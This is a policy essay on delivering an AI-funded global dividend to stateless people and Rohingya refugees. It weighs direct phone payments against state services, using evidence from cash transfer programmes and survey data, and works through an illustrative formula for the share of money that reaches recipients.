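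The Nigerian results are mixed. A World Bank study described in Nairametrics' *FG's cash transfer program had little effect on household consumption, employment* (2024) found that recipients saved more and that the caregivers who received the money were happier and had more say over spending. Another World Bank report, described in Atlantic Post's *World Bank finds Nigeria social safety nets fail the poor*, estimated that poverty among recipients fell by 4.3 percentage points. BOTA's outside evaluators found that its payments were too small to raise household consumption. A dividend of $43 would probably give families a little more security without lifting many of them out of poverty.

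Whether a payment goes to households or individuals also matters when the amount is small. Nigeria paid each household a fixed sum, so people in larger families received less each. Poor families tend to be larger, which helps explain why the poor made up 56% of recipients of Nigeria's benefits but received only 44% of the money, according to Telegraph.ng's *Only 44% of social benefits reach poor Nigerians, says World Bank*. A dividend for each person avoids this problem.

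### Getting permission to pay

A phone payment needs a phone, a SIM card, an account and somewhere to turn the balance into cash. Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh have had trouble with each of these. Bangladesh requires a national identity document to buy a SIM card, and in 2019 it ordered phone companies to cut off service in the camps. Late in 2025 the government moved towards giving refugees SIM cards legally, but they still cannot normally open a bank or mobile money account.

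Bangladesh has also restricted cash aid, partly because it does not want the refugees to settle. The World Food Programme instead gives families a card that works only in approved shops in the camps, and for years loaded it with about $12 per person each month. A $43 dividend would be worth less than four months of that food allowance.

Refugees already receive money from relatives abroad through informal agents or through accounts they borrow from Bangladeshis, usually for a fee. A fund could not openly do the same, because it would break local law and the refugees would be the ones at risk of arrest.

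Banks often refuse people without papers because international standards against money laundering require them to verify who their customers are. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets those standards, allows simpler checks when the risk is low and revised its rules in 2025 to encourage them. An account that can receive only $43 a year would be of little use to a money launderer. Bangladesh could therefore let refugees open limited accounts with their UNHCR registration without breaking the standards.

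Since 2019 Uganda has let refugees register SIM cards with documents from the government's refugee office, and many now receive aid on their phones. Like the iris-scan cash machines in Jordan, this arrangement depends on the host government's agreement.

Sanctions could also block payments. A 2022 UN Security Council resolution exempts humanitarian aid by UN agencies and certain charities from the UN's asset freezes, but a new AI fund might not qualify, and a dividend that everyone receives is not clearly humanitarian aid. Banks may refuse even legal payments because they fear fines. After the Taliban took power in 2021, foreign banks were so reluctant to send money to Afghanistan that the UN flew in banknotes. The Rohingya who remain in Myanmar face a similar difficulty, because the task force asked countries in 2022 to apply extra checks to business with Myanmar.

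Payments to digital wallets can bypass some of the banks. From late 2022, UNHCR sent some displaced Ukrainians digital tokens worth one US dollar each, which they could exchange for cash at MoneyGram offices. But refugees still need a legal place to exchange the tokens, and Bangladesh treats cryptocurrency trading as illegal.

Technology does not remove the need for the host state's consent. Bangladesh controls who enters the camps, approves foreign-funded charity work and licenses the phone companies. But direct payment requires less of the state, which must allow the payments but need not collect the money or decide who is eligible.

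### Schools, clinics and legal status

Governments use their income to provide services that individuals cannot easily buy. If a teacher earned $3,000 a year, paying her would take the whole dividend of 70 people. Parents might agree to share the cost, but each family would be tempted to leave it to the others. Vaccination has the same problem, because it also protects people who did not pay.

"Oil to Cash", a proposal by Todd Moss of the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, is meant to combine the benefits of cash payments and public spending. A government would pay its oil income to citizens in equal amounts and then tax it like any other income. Someone who received $100 and paid $20 of it in tax would see that money leave and have more reason to ask what the government did with it. If the government had kept the whole $100, she might never have known about it.

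Some evidence supports this reasoning. In an Indonesian experiment that Laura Paler published in 2013, people who thought of public money as taxes were more willing to monitor the local budget than people who thought of it as a windfall. But collecting tax from poor people is difficult, and a government that pays out all its oil money may recover too little to run its schools.

The argument is weaker for people without a government, because a refugee who pays tax in Bangladesh can't vote to demand anything in return. The tax would also raise little. Rohingya refugees would receive $52 million a year, so an 8% tax would bring in about $4 million. If half the refugees are children and all the money went to schools, that would be less than $7 a year for each child.

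On the other hand, paying refugees directly does little to weaken a state that was never going to spend the money on them. Bangladesh already shuts Rohingya children out of its ordinary schools, so a dividend that bypasses its budget does not deprive them of teachers. The greater danger is that foreign donors, who pay for most services in the camps, will cut their funding because the refugees now have cash.

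Bypassing a government can even improve its services. BOTA could not pay the Kazakh government, but it shared its methods, which the labour ministry used to design a national cash programme. But Switzerland later rejected a similar foundation and returned other money to Kazakhstan through state agencies, according to CHRI, a group that researches corruption.

Yelizarova acknowledges that some people would prefer governments to provide basic services to everyone, perhaps with money from tax treaties. But those services may exclude stateless people who lack legal status, and a dividend can't give them that status. A refugee who receives $43 still cannot enrol at a university or travel freely if the host state forbids it.

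### What the public wants

In 2026 the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, worked with Yelizarova's Windfall Trust to ask 1,041 people in 64 countries how to share AI wealth. The group's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports that if AI automated many jobs, 57% would want free public services for their community and 10% would want cash. But when asked how a global AI fund should deliver its money, 67% chose cash sent straight to people, and only 9% chose government grants or better public services.

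The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but do not trust governments to provide them. Other answers support this, since 56% distrusted their government and nearly half worried about corruption in an AI fund. But the two questions covered different things, so someone could reasonably want her own country to build hospitals and also doubt that a distant global fund could run them.

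For the fund's early stage, 52% of respondents preferred a small team of experts, but 69% wanted a large representative council once the fund operated worldwide. Almost half would choose the council's members mainly for their expertise, 34% would elect them and 11% would let governments appoint them. When asked which regions the fund should serve first, 64% chose the poorest, even where AI had not caused the poverty.

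The most popular reason for sharing the wealth, chosen by 46%, was that AI is built on shared human knowledge. Another 32% saw sharing as compensation for lost jobs, and 13% as payment for the use of personal data. Compensation was the leading reason in Europe, by 41% to 39%, and in the Middle East and North Africa. The popularity of the shared-knowledge argument may help a fund win support, but the inference from using knowledge to owing payment for it remains weak.

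The sample leaves out most of the people who most need a global fund. The Collective Intelligence Project recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, so participants needed reliable internet access. Two-thirds were under 35 and most lived in cities. The project describes the exercise as a structured dialogue, not a representative poll. A Rohingya refugee who relies on a camp clinic might choose differently between cash and services, so a fund should ask people in the camps before it decides.

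### How much arrives

A simple formula combines the main ways in which money fails to reach people:

share delivered = coverage × (1 − running cost) × (1 − diversion)

Coverage is the share of the intended recipients whom a route can find and pay. Running cost is the share of the money meant for those people that is spent on enrolment, staff and fees. Diversion is the share of the remaining money that people other than the recipients take. The formula assumes that each person is due the same amount.

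Suppose a host state covers 20% of its unrepresented people, spends 5% of the money on running costs and loses 10% of the rest to diversion. It would deliver 17% of the money intended for them (0.20 × 0.95 × 0.90). A direct route that covers 60%, spends 15% and loses 5% would deliver 48% (0.60 × 0.85 × 0.95). Of $645 million set aside for 15 million people, about $110 million would reach them through states, compared with $312 million directly. These rates are illustrative, though the 15% for running costs is close to BOTA's overheads.

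The direct route delivers more here only because it covers more people. The state costs less to run, so it would deliver slightly more if both routes covered the same people. If the direct route covers 60% of the group, the state delivers more once it covers more than about 57%.

| Illustrative case | Coverage | Running cost | Diversion | Share delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State that mostly ignores refugees | 20% | 5% | 10% | 17% |
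| State that includes them | 95% | 5% | 10% | 81% |
| Direct payment with the state's consent | 60% | 15% | 5% | 48% |
| Direct payment where few may own accounts | 15% | 15% | 5% | 12% |
| Direct payment where camp bosses take half | 60% | 15% | 50% | 26% |

Thailand may already be closer to the second row for the stateless people it has given permanent residence, so paying them through the state would probably be better. Bangladesh now resembles the fourth row, and until it relaxes its rules, paying people directly could do worse than a poor state programme.

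Direct payment can also deliver less than the state when payments are small, because enrolling someone costs about the same whether she is due $43 or $1,000. In the illustration, direct payment falls behind the 17% that the state delivers once running costs pass 70%, or about $30 of a $43 dividend. New organisations can easily exceed this. At BOTA's reported spending rates, a direct route with the same coverage and diversion would have delivered about 5% in its first year, 16% in its second and 26% in its third. A fund should therefore judge a new payment system over several years, and use an existing one where it can.

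The formula counts money as lost if a route cannot deliver it. A fund that pays directly could instead hold that money in its reserve for unclaimed shares. A host state that received money for people it did not cover would be more likely to spend it on something else.

It also counts a dollar of services as equal to a dollar of cash. At the rates in the first example, state services would have to be worth about 2.8 times their cost to match direct payments. Clean water or vaccines might be worth that much in a camp that had neither, but a poorly run training course would not.

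### Combining the routes

A fund could pay people by phone where possible and pay an agency to reach the others in person. Suppose the agency reached half of the 40% whom the phone route missed, spent 25% of its money on running costs and lost 10% of the rest to diversion. The share delivered would rise by 13.5 percentage points, from 48% to about 62%. Agencies are best at this kind of work, since in northern Iraq they distributed food well but struggled with construction.

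Host states may agree more readily if their own citizens gain. Besides paying the same dividend outside a camp as inside it, the fund could give the surrounding district extra money for schools and clinics that refugees may also use. This money should not rise with the number of refugees in the camp, or officials, like the gatekeepers in Mogadishu, would have a reason to stop people from leaving.

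An independent foundation makes sense where the state is hostile but will tolerate an outside body, as Kazakhstan did. BOTA, the foundation there, had very high early costs, so one foundation should serve several countries with the same accounting and payment systems. Local trustees could still decide how it works in each country.

In Bangladesh, the quickest way to start would be to add the dividend to the food cards that refugees already carry. Most of the camps' residents have these cards, and the government permits them. The balance would be worth less than cash, because families could spend it only in approved shops and could not use it to pay a debt or a doctor. The fund could ask Bangladesh to let refugees withdraw a small part of the balance in cash, then raise the limit if prices and crime did not increase.
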